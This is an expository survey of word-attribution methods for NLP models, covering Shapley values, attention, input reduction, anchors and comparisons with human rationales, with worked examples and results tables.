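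These are the same numbers that LIME produced with equal weights, but this match is specific to two-word texts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced a family of approximations called SHAP, shows that LIME's usual regression weights do not always produce Shapley values, but that one particular set does. The paper's Kernel SHAP method uses that set, which gives the most weight to texts that keep nearly all the words or almost none.

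The paper also shows that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Theorists have since proved that scores with similar guarantees can still fail to show how a model responds when a feature changes.

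Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Long sentences have too many possible orders for adding the words to try them all, so software samples some at random, and each one takes as many runs as there are words. The larger concern for text is that many of those runs use only fragments of the sentence. Every size of S gets equal weight in the average, so for a 20-word sentence half of each score comes from texts with nine or fewer of the other 19 words. One-twentieth comes from comparing the word on its own with an empty text. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that such unfamiliar combinations could distort the scores. This seems a real risk for language, since a SQuAD model stayed confident on the single word "did".

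### The debate about attention

Many networks already contain numbers that look like importance scores. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and combines the words' vectors in those proportions. The weights require no extra computation, and researchers often displayed them as heatmaps.

In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that "attention is not explanation". They found that attention weights in LSTM classifiers correlated only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and that very different weights could produce similar predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that the value of attention depends on how one defines and tests an explanation, according to a summary by Shilpika and colleagues.

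Wiegreffe and Pinter also introduced a check that gives every word the same weight to see whether accuracy falls. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran it on two models in *Order in the Court*. On SNLI, a two-way LSTM scored 80.4% with equal weights and 80.7% with learned ones. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 77.0% with equal weights and 87.1% with learned ones. The LSTM hardly needed attention for this task, so poor explanations from its weights don't rule out useful ones from models that do need attention.

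Even where attention matters, it is only part of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a word can affect an LSTM's output through the network's memory as well as through attention. In later models, each layer mixes information between words, so an attention weight in an upper layer no longer corresponds to a single input word.

The two sides never settled whether weak agreement with other scores counts against attention, because nobody had shown that the other scores were right. More recent results depend on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the sentences with the highest attention and compared the effect with removing those their own method ranked highest. The response changed about as much for Llama-3-8B, but much less for Phi-3-mini.

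### How far the methods disagree

Neely and colleagues compared word rankings on 500 test examples from each of five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average τ between methods other than attention was 0.27, which means they ordered about 63% of pairs the same way if there were no ties. This average was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Attention had an average τ of 0.17 with the other methods.

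| Methods compared | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, DistilBERT | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produce nearly the same word rankings for the LSTM on film reviews, but almost unrelated rankings for DistilBERT on the same data. Their agreement on one model is therefore little evidence that they will agree on another.

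Users usually look only at the top few words. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared the top 11 words chosen by different methods for an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. Eleven is a quarter of the average sentence length, so random choices would overlap by about 25%. Gradient size and gradient × input, two closely related scores, shared 61% of their top words. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of the top words appeared in both lists at the same rank. But this measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list shifts all the others out of place.

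In text summarization, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a Spearman rank correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT but only 0.10 between attention and LIME.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate survey, 86% of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or a statement that the respondent didn't know.

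### Error or different measurements?

Word-importance methods can legitimately disagree. "Dull" scores 0.02 with leave-one-out and 0.27 as a Shapley value, and both numbers are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues show that even two methods with the completeness property can differ. In their example, the function is min(x₁, x₂), the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each number half the credit because the minimum rises only once both have been restored to their input values, regardless of the order. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

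If a model added up separate contributions from its words, like the invented one above, and every method used zero vectors for missing words, then gradient × input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values would rank the words identically. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from interactions between words and from different baselines and removal operators. This fits the lower agreement for DistilBERT, the more complex of the two models.

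However, part of the disagreement looks like error. Neely's team included two approximations of Shapley values, one based on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.28. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable. But if both are supposed to estimate the same values, they can't both be accurate unless most words have almost equal scores. LIME also adds random error, since each new set of damaged copies gives slightly different coefficients.

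Agreement is a poor test of quality because two methods can share a fault. Neely and colleagues recommend testing each method directly instead. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a longer version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. That may help someone choose a readable heatmap, but it selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

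Direct tests have not identified a best method either. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared gradient, attention and other scores on Llama and Mistral models. They measured how well the output was preserved when the words kept were mostly high-scoring ones, and no method consistently outperformed the others.

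Correlations over whole sentences may also overstate the disagreement. A review may contain two or three decisive words and a dozen that hardly matter, but the correlation gives every pair of unimportant words as much weight as a pair of decisive ones. Neely and colleagues doubt that even human annotators could rank the unimportant words consistently. Ranking them inconsistently is harmless in a heatmap, which leaves them uncoloured, but it matters for any procedure that has to pick the single least important word.

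## Input reduction: removing unimportant words until the prediction changes

Heatmaps highlight the highest-scoring words. Feng and colleagues instead deleted the lowest-scoring word, rescored the remaining words, and repeated this for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They called the procedure input reduction, and the text it leaves is the reduced input. If the scores are right, the reduced input should consist of the words the prediction depends on.

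### The algorithm

1. Run the model on the full text and note the predicted label ŷ.
2. Score each remaining word by how far the confidence in ŷ falls without it.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the model on the shortened text. If it still predicts ŷ, return to step 2.
5. If the prediction has changed, put the last word back and stop.

The correct label plays no part, so researchers can reduce wrong predictions as well as right ones.

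Removing every word from a 20-word sentence, one at a time, would take 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 model runs with leave-one-out scores. Feng and colleagues used the gradient score instead, which takes about 20 runs and 20 backward passes. The gradient can misestimate how much confidence falls when a word is removed, but these errors matter less here because input reduction only requires finding the least important word at each step. Feng and colleagues report that the gradient selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search.

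They also added a beam search, which follows several orders of deletion in parallel. At each step, it may delete any of the k lowest-scoring words, not just the lowest, where k is the beam width. They set k to five because wider beams gave similar results. The beam narrows as the text gets shorter, to max(1, min(k, L − 3)) for a text of L words. With k = 5, the search considers five words while at least eight remain, and only one when four or fewer remain.

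Feng and colleagues used beam search to find the shortest possible reduced inputs, which they expected might also be the most meaningless. A single pass that always deleted the lowest-scoring word would probably leave slightly more text.

### A reduction that works

Leave-one-out worked poorly on the review "dull and tedious film" because each adjective made the other look unnecessary, but input reduction handles it well. The table extends the invented numbers from earlier.

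| Text | Confidence in "negative" | Lowest-scoring word | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull and tedious film | 0.95 | and | 0.00 |
| dull tedious film | 0.95 | film | 0.01 |
| dull tedious | 0.94 | dull | 0.02 |
| tedious | 0.92 | | |

If an empty text gets a confidence of 0.40, as "and film" did, the procedure stops at "tedious". The word's score has risen from 0.03 in the full text to 0.52, which shows why the procedure rescores the words after every deletion. A reader would accept "tedious" as a reason for the label, but the reduced input does not show that "dull" would have worked too.

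### The Broncos and Tesla questions

Feng and colleagues ran their main experiments on three tasks with two-part inputs, and reduced only one part.

| Dataset | Part reduced | Part left whole | Model | Average length after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | question | passage | DrQA Document Reader | 2.27 words |
| SNLI | hypothesis | premise | BiMPM | 1.50 words |
| VQA | question | image | Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer | 2.30 words |

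All three models process text with LSTMs. For SQuAD, the model had to select exactly the same stretch of the passage after every deletion.

Throughout the full reduction of the question about the Broncos' practice site, the model answers "Stanford University." The two confidence values are for the beginning and end of the answer.

| Question | Confidences | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
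| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The question stops making sense after the first deletion, but the model's confidence barely changes until "Where" is removed five deletions later. Even then, the answer stays the same, because the model chooses the stretch of text with the highest product of the two confidences, and a product of 0.20 can still be the highest. Reduction stops only when the answer changes, so the model can keep its prediction on a reduced input while losing much of its confidence.

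In the passage for another SQuAD example, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction shortens the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still answers "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

The SNLI example is odd in a different way, because the one word left after reduction is something the premise and hypothesis agree on. The premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model correctly predicts a contradiction, and still does when the hypothesis is reduced to "dancing", though its confidence falls from 0.977 to 0.706.

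Model confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Some of this stability is built into the procedure, because each step deletes the word whose removal is expected to lower confidence least. But the procedure can only find fragments that keep confidence high if such fragments exist. It is surprising that they do, because people tested by Feng and colleagues were much less able to answer correctly when given these fragments.

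The choice of tasks makes the results more striking. Feng and colleagues report similar results for film reviews and quiz questions, but they presented two-part tasks because a one-word question or hypothesis is obviously too short. A one-word review like "tedious", however, can be enough to justify its label.

### What the reduced input guarantees

Input reduction stops before the model's prediction changes, so the model is exactly as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the full texts. This equal accuracy follows from the stopping rule and is not a finding. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only when the words are deleted, and replacing them with mask tokens might change it.

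The procedure does not guarantee that the remaining words matter. When the question is reduced to "did", the model still receives the whole passage. If it would give the same answer to a blank question, then any other word could have been left instead of "did" without changing the answer.

The reduced input also may not be the shortest possible. Suppose a positive review has shrunk to "superb not bad". Deleting "superb" affects the prediction little because "not bad" is still positive, whereas deleting "not" or "bad" leaves a mixed message. The procedure therefore deletes "superb" and stops at "not bad", because removing either remaining word would make the prediction negative. A different order of deletion would have reached "superb" alone, which is shorter. Beam search makes finding this shorter input more likely but not certain.

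Feng and colleagues also often found more than one reduced input of the same minimum length for a single input. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) call such fragments "minimal prediction preserving inputs" in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, but "minimal" can mean several things here.

### Degrees of minimality

Software engineers had already separated these meanings while shrinking inputs that crash programs. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes an algorithm called delta debugging, which splits the input in half and keeps a half that still causes the crash. If neither half does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, then the input without each piece. It stops when removing any single part makes the crash disappear. In one case, it reduced 896 lines of HTML that crashed the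 Mozilla browser to a single line.

An expanded version of the paper, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, distinguishes three degrees of minimality. Translated to text, they are:

- A global minimum is a reduced input such that no smaller selection of the original words preserves the prediction. "Superb" is one in the example above.
- A local minimum is a reduced input from which no combination of words can go. "Not bad" is one if the model does not predict "positive" for an empty text.
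- A 1-minimal input is one from which no single word can go, although removing two or more together might still work.

The difference between the last two is easy to see in code. Hildebrandt and Zeller reduced a program that crashed a compiler from 755 characters to 77, which still included a pair of round brackets. Removing one bracket leaves an invalid program that doesn't trigger the crash, so both brackets stay. 1-minimality doesn't require testing what happens when both are removed.

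Confirming that a 20-word input is a local minimum would require testing all of its roughly one million subsets. Delta debugging reaches a 1-minimal result for n words in at most n² + 3n tests, or 460 for 20 words.

If there are only two labels, input reduction with exact leave-one-out scores also gives a 1-minimal result. Deleting the lowest-scoring word leaves the highest confidence in ŷ, so if that deletion pushes the confidence below 0.5, every other deletion does too.

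The argument fails when there are three labels. Deleting one word might leave probabilities of 0.40 for "contradiction", 0.45 for "neutral" and 0.15 for "entailment", which changes the prediction and stops the procedure. Deleting another word might leave 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, which preserves "contradiction" even though its probability falls further. Gradient scores are also only estimates, so the word with the lowest estimate may not have the lowest true score. Checking every one-word deletion from the reduced input would address both problems, and takes only two or three extra runs when that input has two or three words.

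Researchers have since applied the same idea to models that look for security flaws in programs. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) shrinks a flawed program while the model still reports a flaw, then checks whether the remaining snippet contains the original flaw, which requires no human opinion about what looks meaningful. Three models scored much lower when detections that failed this check no longer counted. *Data-Driven AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (2021), which uses delta debugging, gives an example of the same failure in a model whose F1 score, which penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, was 97 out of 100.

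Delta debugging also works on prompts for chatbots. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a worked example that taught six language models to turn programming instructions into logical expressions. They accepted a deletion only if the model still produced the same expressions for two test cases, and repeated each successful test because a model's output can vary between runs. On average, they could delete 65% of the characters. The identifiers and logical expressions mattered more than the ordinary prose, so the remaining text was much less strange than "did". One likely reason is that far fewer fragments can produce a whole set of expressions than one of three labels.

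### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, require the remaining words to preserve a minimum level of confidence, not just the label. If S is a set of words and x_S is the text with all other words masked, S is a sufficient input subset when

f(ŷ | x_S) ≥ τ,

and no smaller set within S also reaches the threshold τ. They mask a word by replacing its values with their average in the data, so the text keeps its length. Zeros affected predictions more than averages did, which suggested that zeros were a less neutral choice.

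Their search masks words one at a time, always choosing the word whose masking lowers the confidence least. Unlike input reduction, it continues after the confidence falls below the threshold τ, because the confidence may recover later, as when "not" and then "bad" are masked in a review. Once every word is masked, the search restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ again.

The result is 1-minimal for any number of labels because the test applies to the confidence itself. Establishing full minimality would take too long, as in delta debugging, because it requires checking every smaller set.

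The search then masks the subset it has found and looks for another among the remaining words, stopping when the remaining words no longer reach τ. If masking had the same effect as deletion, the search would return "tedious" and then "dull" for "dull and tedious film" with τ = 0.9, revealing the redundancy that input reduction hides. The search returns nothing if the fully masked text already reaches τ. If the Tesla model gave its answer confidently to a blank question, this rule would prevent the search from returning "did" as an explanation.

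Carter and colleagues tested the method on models that predict ratings from beer reviews. The word subsets for a positive aroma rating included "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "smell amazing wonderful", which most readers would probably accept as reasons for the rating. The method differs from input reduction in its threshold, mask and task, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference made the fragments more sensible.

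A high confidence threshold does not by itself ensure that the remaining input is meaningful. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used a threshold of 0.99 for models that classify small pictures. The sufficient subsets averaged less than 5% of the pixels and looked meaningless. For larger pictures, they replaced the exhaustive search with gradients, as Feng and colleagues had done for text. The gradient version still guarantees that the pixels are sufficient, but may keep more of them than necessary.

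### Anchors

A word can be sufficient when the rest of the text is missing, but not when other words take its place. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, test for the second kind of sufficiency. An anchor is a set of words that keeps the prediction almost constant while the other words vary. In the notation used here, A is an anchor if

P(the model predicts ŷ for z) ≥ τ,

where z is a random variation of the text that keeps every word in A. They set τ to 0.95. Each replaced word gives way to a random one of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely, so the sentences stay the same length and mostly grammatical.

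The search starts with no words and repeatedly adds the word that makes the prediction most stable, until the set passes the test. Since it can't try every variation, it samples enough of them to be confident in the result. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad". Neither word is enough alone. LIME scores the two separately, which would wrongly suggest that "not" is positive in other reviews too.

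Anchors can be as strange as reduced inputs. A visual question answering model correctly answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" The altered question is a normal English sentence, so broken grammar can't explain the second answer.

The main differences between the four methods are:

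| Method | What must stay the same | What happens to the other words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reduction | Predicted label | Deleted | A short text that preserves the label |
| Sufficient input subsets | Confidence of at least τ | Replaced by average values | One or more separate sets of words |
| Anchors | Label in at least 95% of variations | Replaced by similar words | A rule that also covers similar texts |
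| Delta debugging | Outcome of any chosen test | Deleted | A 1-minimal input |

### Differences between implementations

Some software versions of input reduction differ from the original procedure. AllenNLP, a library for language-processing research, uses a beam width of three by default and lets users list tokens to ignore. A search with a narrower beam tries fewer deletion orders, so it may miss a shorter fragment.

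TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models, makes a larger change by using a greedy search and forbidding changes to stopwords, which are very common words such as "the", "did" and "on". With a standard stopword list, the Tesla question could not shrink to "did", because "What" and "on" would also have to stay. The constraint therefore protects the words that carry the least meaning, while the search could still delete "Tesla", "spend" and "money".

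TextAttack also compares each prediction with the correct label instead of the model's original prediction. It skips any text that the model gets wrong, so a developer who wants to know which words led to a mistake would need a different version. TextAttack's score rewards shorter texts first and uses confidence only to break ties. A developer who finds that only function words remain should check the stopword setting before drawing conclusions about the model.

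## How closely the selected words match human judgement

Fragments that look meaningless, like "did", may not be typical, so Feng and colleagues tested reduced inputs on paid online crowd workers. For each of their three tasks, they reduced 200 examples that the model had classified correctly. One group of workers did the task with the original inputs, and another with the reduced ones.

In a second experiment, workers saw an original input and two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by random deletion. They chose which shortened version they preferred.

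| Task | Score on originals | Score on reduced inputs | Preferred the reduced input to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the correct one. The other figures are percentages of correct answers. The models would score 100% on both versions by design, so the useful comparison is between the two groups of people. Their scores differ by 49 points on SQuAD and 36 on VQA.

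Some reduced questions still contain a hint about the answer. For example, "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" is reduced to "Who the defeat the". A person might guess that the answer is a defeated team, but the passage names two teams the Broncos beat, the Steelers and the Patriots.

### Why the SNLI rows differ

The SNLI results are harder to interpret, because workers who can't tell the answer may favour one label. A worker who always answers "neutral" gets every neutral pair right and every other pair wrong. If workers guess without using the premise or the hypothesis, their accuracies on the three labels add up to 100%, however they divide their guesses. The sum was 208% on the original pairs and 141% on the reduced pairs, so the workers kept nearly two-fifths of their advantage over guessing. Feng and colleagues write that reduced examples "lack information to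 support the prediction of any label", but that claim seems too strong for this task.

The score on neutral pairs hardly fell, probably for two reasons. Workers agreed with the dataset on only 55% of the full neutral pairs, so the score had little room to fall, and "neutral" is a natural answer for someone who is unsure. Contradiction pairs may have held up because one word can be enough when the premise is still visible. A worker who reads that a man is inspecting a uniform and then sees only "sleeping" can reasonably answer "contradiction". A single word can't establish entailment in the same way, because entailment requires a full statement that the premise makes true.

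The preferences are close to even in three of the five rows. With 200 judgements per row, chance alone would usually produce a figure between 43% and 57%. The VQA figure is clearly above this range, so people found the reduced questions about pictures somewhat better than random fragments. The entailment figure is just below the range. However, people were often choosing between two single words, and they may have no real preference when both options are bad.

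### The test with newer models

Longpre and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on 100 SQuAD examples and included random fragments of the same length. They reduced the questions with BERT and XLNet, which, unlike the model Feng and colleagues used, were trained on large amounts of general text before they were trained on questions. An exact match means the person's answer is the same as the correct one.

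| Question shown to people | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 82.3% |
| Reduced with BERT | 41.6 | 32.0% |
| Reduced with XLNet | 37.6 | 26.0% |
| Random words from the question | 26.5 | 17.0% |

People could answer 17% of the questions from a few random words, since the passage limits the plausible answers. With BERT's reduced questions they scored 15 percentage points higher, only about a quarter of the gain from seeing the full question. That 15-point gain is probably real, but the 9-point gain with XLNet's reduced questions could be chance in a sample of this size.

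Longpre and colleagues conclude that general pretraining does not make reduced questions easier for people to understand. They base this on a comparison of their exact-match scores with the 31.7 from the earlier experiment, but Feng and colleagues report that number as an F1 score. On F1, people did better with BERT's and XLNet's reduced questions than with the older model's, but they also did better on the original questions. As a share of their scores on the originals, people's scores on the reduced questions were 46% for BERT, 41% for XLNet and 39% for the older model, so the conclusion still seems roughly right.

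On SQuAD, 40% of the reduced questions were empty, making this the most common result. In those cases the model gave the same answer without any question, so there are no words left for a person to judge as meaningful or not.

The shortness of the fragments does not fully explain why people struggled. For the question about where the Broncos practised, the two words "Broncos practice" would probably be enough for most readers. Neither experiment gave people the two or three words that leave-one-out scores highest in the full question. Doing so would have directly tested whether the words highlighted in a heatmap are more meaningful than those left by input reduction.

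### Where the claim about leave-one-out comes from

Feng and colleagues ask why leave-one-out selects words that look reasonable to people while input reduction leaves nonsense. Their experiments support only the claim about input reduction. They cite two papers for the claim about leave-one-out but don't test it themselves.

Li and colleagues present their word lists and heatmaps without human ratings. In one heatmap, the LSTMs highlight an exclamation mark as well as sentiment words. Li and colleagues count this as a success because the mark strengthens the sentiment, but readers might disagree.

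The other is by Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, who describe the evaluation by Li and colleagues as purely anecdotal. Their own standard of comparison is logistic regression, a simple model that learns one weight for each word and adds up the weights, so they don't test against human judgement either. The model's weights for sentiment words usually look sensible, so they treated these weights as the correct answer and measured how closely each method's scores for an LSTM followed them.

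On film reviews, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.72 with these weights. Contextual decomposition, a new method that separates a phrase's contribution from that of the surrounding text, reached 0.76. The remaining methods, including leave-one-out, reached at most 0.51. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the differences were smaller, and contextual decomposition was not the best.

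Murdoch and colleagues also give an example in which leave-one-out fails. In a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", leave-one-out and the other existing methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The paper therefore only weakly supports the claim that leave-one-out matches human perception.

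However, leave-one-out may not have been wrong about "favorite". The word is positive on its own, but a person marking the evidence for "negative" might well mark the whole phrase. A negative score would then agree with the human rationale.

### Measuring agreement

Later researchers compared attributions with human rationales directly. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, defines several ways to score the match. In an invented example of this scoring, a person marks "thin", "fall" and "flat" as the evidence that the review "The plot is thin and the jokes fall flat" is negative. A word-importance method ranks the nine words as follows.

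| Rank | Word | Attribution | Marked by the person? | Share of words marked up to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flat | 0.40 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | thin | 0.25 | yes | 2/2 |
| 3 | plot | 0.12 | no | 2/3 |
| 4 | jokes | 0.08 | no | 2/4 |
| 5 | fall | 0.05 | yes | 3/5 |
| 6–9 | the, is, and, the | below 0.05 | no | |

Attributions are numbers and the person's marks are yes or no, so comparing them usually starts with choosing a threshold. If the heatmap colours every word that scores at least 0.10, those words are "flat", "thin" and "plot".

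- Precision is the share of coloured words that the person marked, which is 2/3.
- Recall is the share of marked words that the heatmap coloured, which is also 2/3.
- Token F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the words in both sets by the words in either set. Two words are in both and four are in either, so the result is 0.50.

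ERASER applies IoU to continuous stretches of text, counts partial matches and computes an F1 score from them. Other papers, including those below, apply IoU to all the coloured words at once.

Average precision needs no threshold. It is the average of the shares in the last column at the marked words: (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87. This is a common way to calculate the area under the precision–recall curve, the measure that ERASER uses for methods that give every word a number.

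The threshold can change the result considerably. At 0.05 the heatmap colours five words, including all three marked ones, and token F1 rises to 0.75. A heatmap that colours all nine words scores 0.50, although it gives no information about which words matter. Colouring every word gives a token F1 of 2p / (1 + p) and an IoU of p, where p is the share of words that people marked. A random ranking has an average precision of roughly p. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the words people marked.

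### Agreement by method

Pham and colleagues scored several methods against human rationales, using classifiers built on BERT. They set negative attributions to zero because annotators mark only words that support a label, and they used the threshold that worked best for each method. For e-SNLI, they counted a word as marked if at least two annotators had highlighted it, then repeated the comparison requiring at least three.

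| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Leave-one-out (deletion) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Film reviews | Input marginalization | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| e-SNLI, two annotators | Leave-one-out (deletion) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| e-SNLI, two annotators | Input marginalization | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
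| e-SNLI, three annotators | Leave-one-out (deletion) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| e-SNLI, three annotators | Input marginalization | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| MultiRC | Leave-one-out (deletion) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| MultiRC | Input marginalization | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

On the film reviews and e-SNLI, people marked about half of the words that leave-one-out highlights, and the method finds about three-fifths of all the marked words. This is a fairly loose match, and for the film reviews it is weaker than it looks. Pham and colleagues report that 37% of the tokens in these reviews are important according to the human annotations. If that share applies to the annotations in the table, a heatmap that highlighted every token would have a token F1 of 0.54 and an IoU of 0.37. Leave-one-out has no better a token F1 than this, and its IoU is worse.

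Leave-one-out has a precision of 0.48, so the words it colours are still more likely than average (0.37) to be ones that people marked. On e-SNLI, where people mark about a fifth of the words, its token F1 is 0.54, while colouring every word would give only about 0.33.

Scores also vary widely between sentences, which the averages don't show. In a review that calls a director "a very original artist", leave-one-out coloured every marked word and had an IoU of 0.80, while marginalization had an IoU of 0.17.

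The low MultiRC scores come partly from the form of the annotations. Annotators marked whole sentences, and Pham and colleagues treated every word in a marked sentence as important. A heatmap can match these annotations only by colouring words like "the" along with the relevant ones. This lowers recall most, because a method that picks out a few decisive words in a long passage leaves most of the marked words uncoloured.

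### Models that select their own evidence

Some models first select part of the text and then predict the label from that part. Researchers can score these selections against human rationales in the same way as attributions, although the selections are not attributions themselves. *ERASER* includes such models, and *Why do you think that?* (2020) compares several on three ERASER datasets. One is FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim.

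One selector, by Lei and colleagues, comes in two versions. The first learns only from labels, and the second also learns from human rationales.

| Dataset | Training | Label score | Token F1 with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Labels only | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| FEVER | Labels and rationales | 71.9 | 23.4 |
| MultiRC | Labels only | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| MultiRC | Labels and rationales | 65.5 | 45.6 |

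Learning from rationales made the selections much more like people's but hardly improved the predicted labels, so better agreement with people doesn't have to come with better predictions. The first version had a token F1 of exactly zero, which suggests that it selected almost nothing, yet its label scores were nearly as good.

Agreement also depends heavily on the dataset. DeYoung and colleagues trained a BERT-based selector on human rationales, and its token F1 was 81.2 on FEVER, 41.2 on MultiRC and 14.5 on long film reviews. Annotators marked only about a fifteenth of the words in those reviews, so a selector can easily score low there by choosing valid evidence that nobody marked.

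### Recent studies of language models

Users can also ask a chatbot to explain its answer, which is a newer alternative to attributions. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues in which attributions for large language models agreed better with human rationales than the models' own explanations did.

Other recent work still uses classifiers. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) compared three models on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts labelled "normal", "offensive" or "hate speech". The models were BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a version of RoBERTa also trained to predict which words people had marked and to hide which group of people a post was about. The table gives average precision.

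| Model | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| RoBERTa with additional training | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Switching from SHAP to integrated gradients raises the score by 0.07 to 0.09, about as much as switching from BERT to the specially trained model, so a low score could be due to either the method or the model. In a separate comparison, adding only the goal of predicting the words people marked raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.55 to 0.58. Because this training used people's marks, the gain shows that training can make explanations more plausible, not that the explanation method itself improved.

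Talukdar and colleagues also report an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.26 for BERT with integrated gradients. The low score may be partly due to their rule of highlighting the top half of the words in every post. If people mark a fifth of the words, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.40 under this rule, and a random one about 0.17.

Agreement varied with the group a post was about. For BERT with integrated gradients, average precision was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. (The paper's summary gives the largest gap as 0.08, but these figures differ by 0.11.) The method may not be the cause, because if annotators marked a larger share of the words in posts about women, even a random ranking would score higher on those posts. Talukdar and colleagues also acknowledge that the figure for refugees is based on relatively few posts.

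### The limits of human rationales

All of these scores treat the human rationale as the correct answer, but rationales depend on how researchers collect them. Nobody marked evidence in the short film reviews. Annotators for the Stanford treebank rated the sentiment of phrases, and researchers later converted those ratings into rationales. Pham and colleagues kept phrases with clearly positive or negative ratings, provided they covered no more than half the sentence, and their rationales contain 37% of the tokens. Kamp and colleagues followed a procedure by Carton and colleagues, and their rationales contain 46%. Selecting every word would give a token F1 of 0.54 against the first set of rationales and 0.63 against the second.

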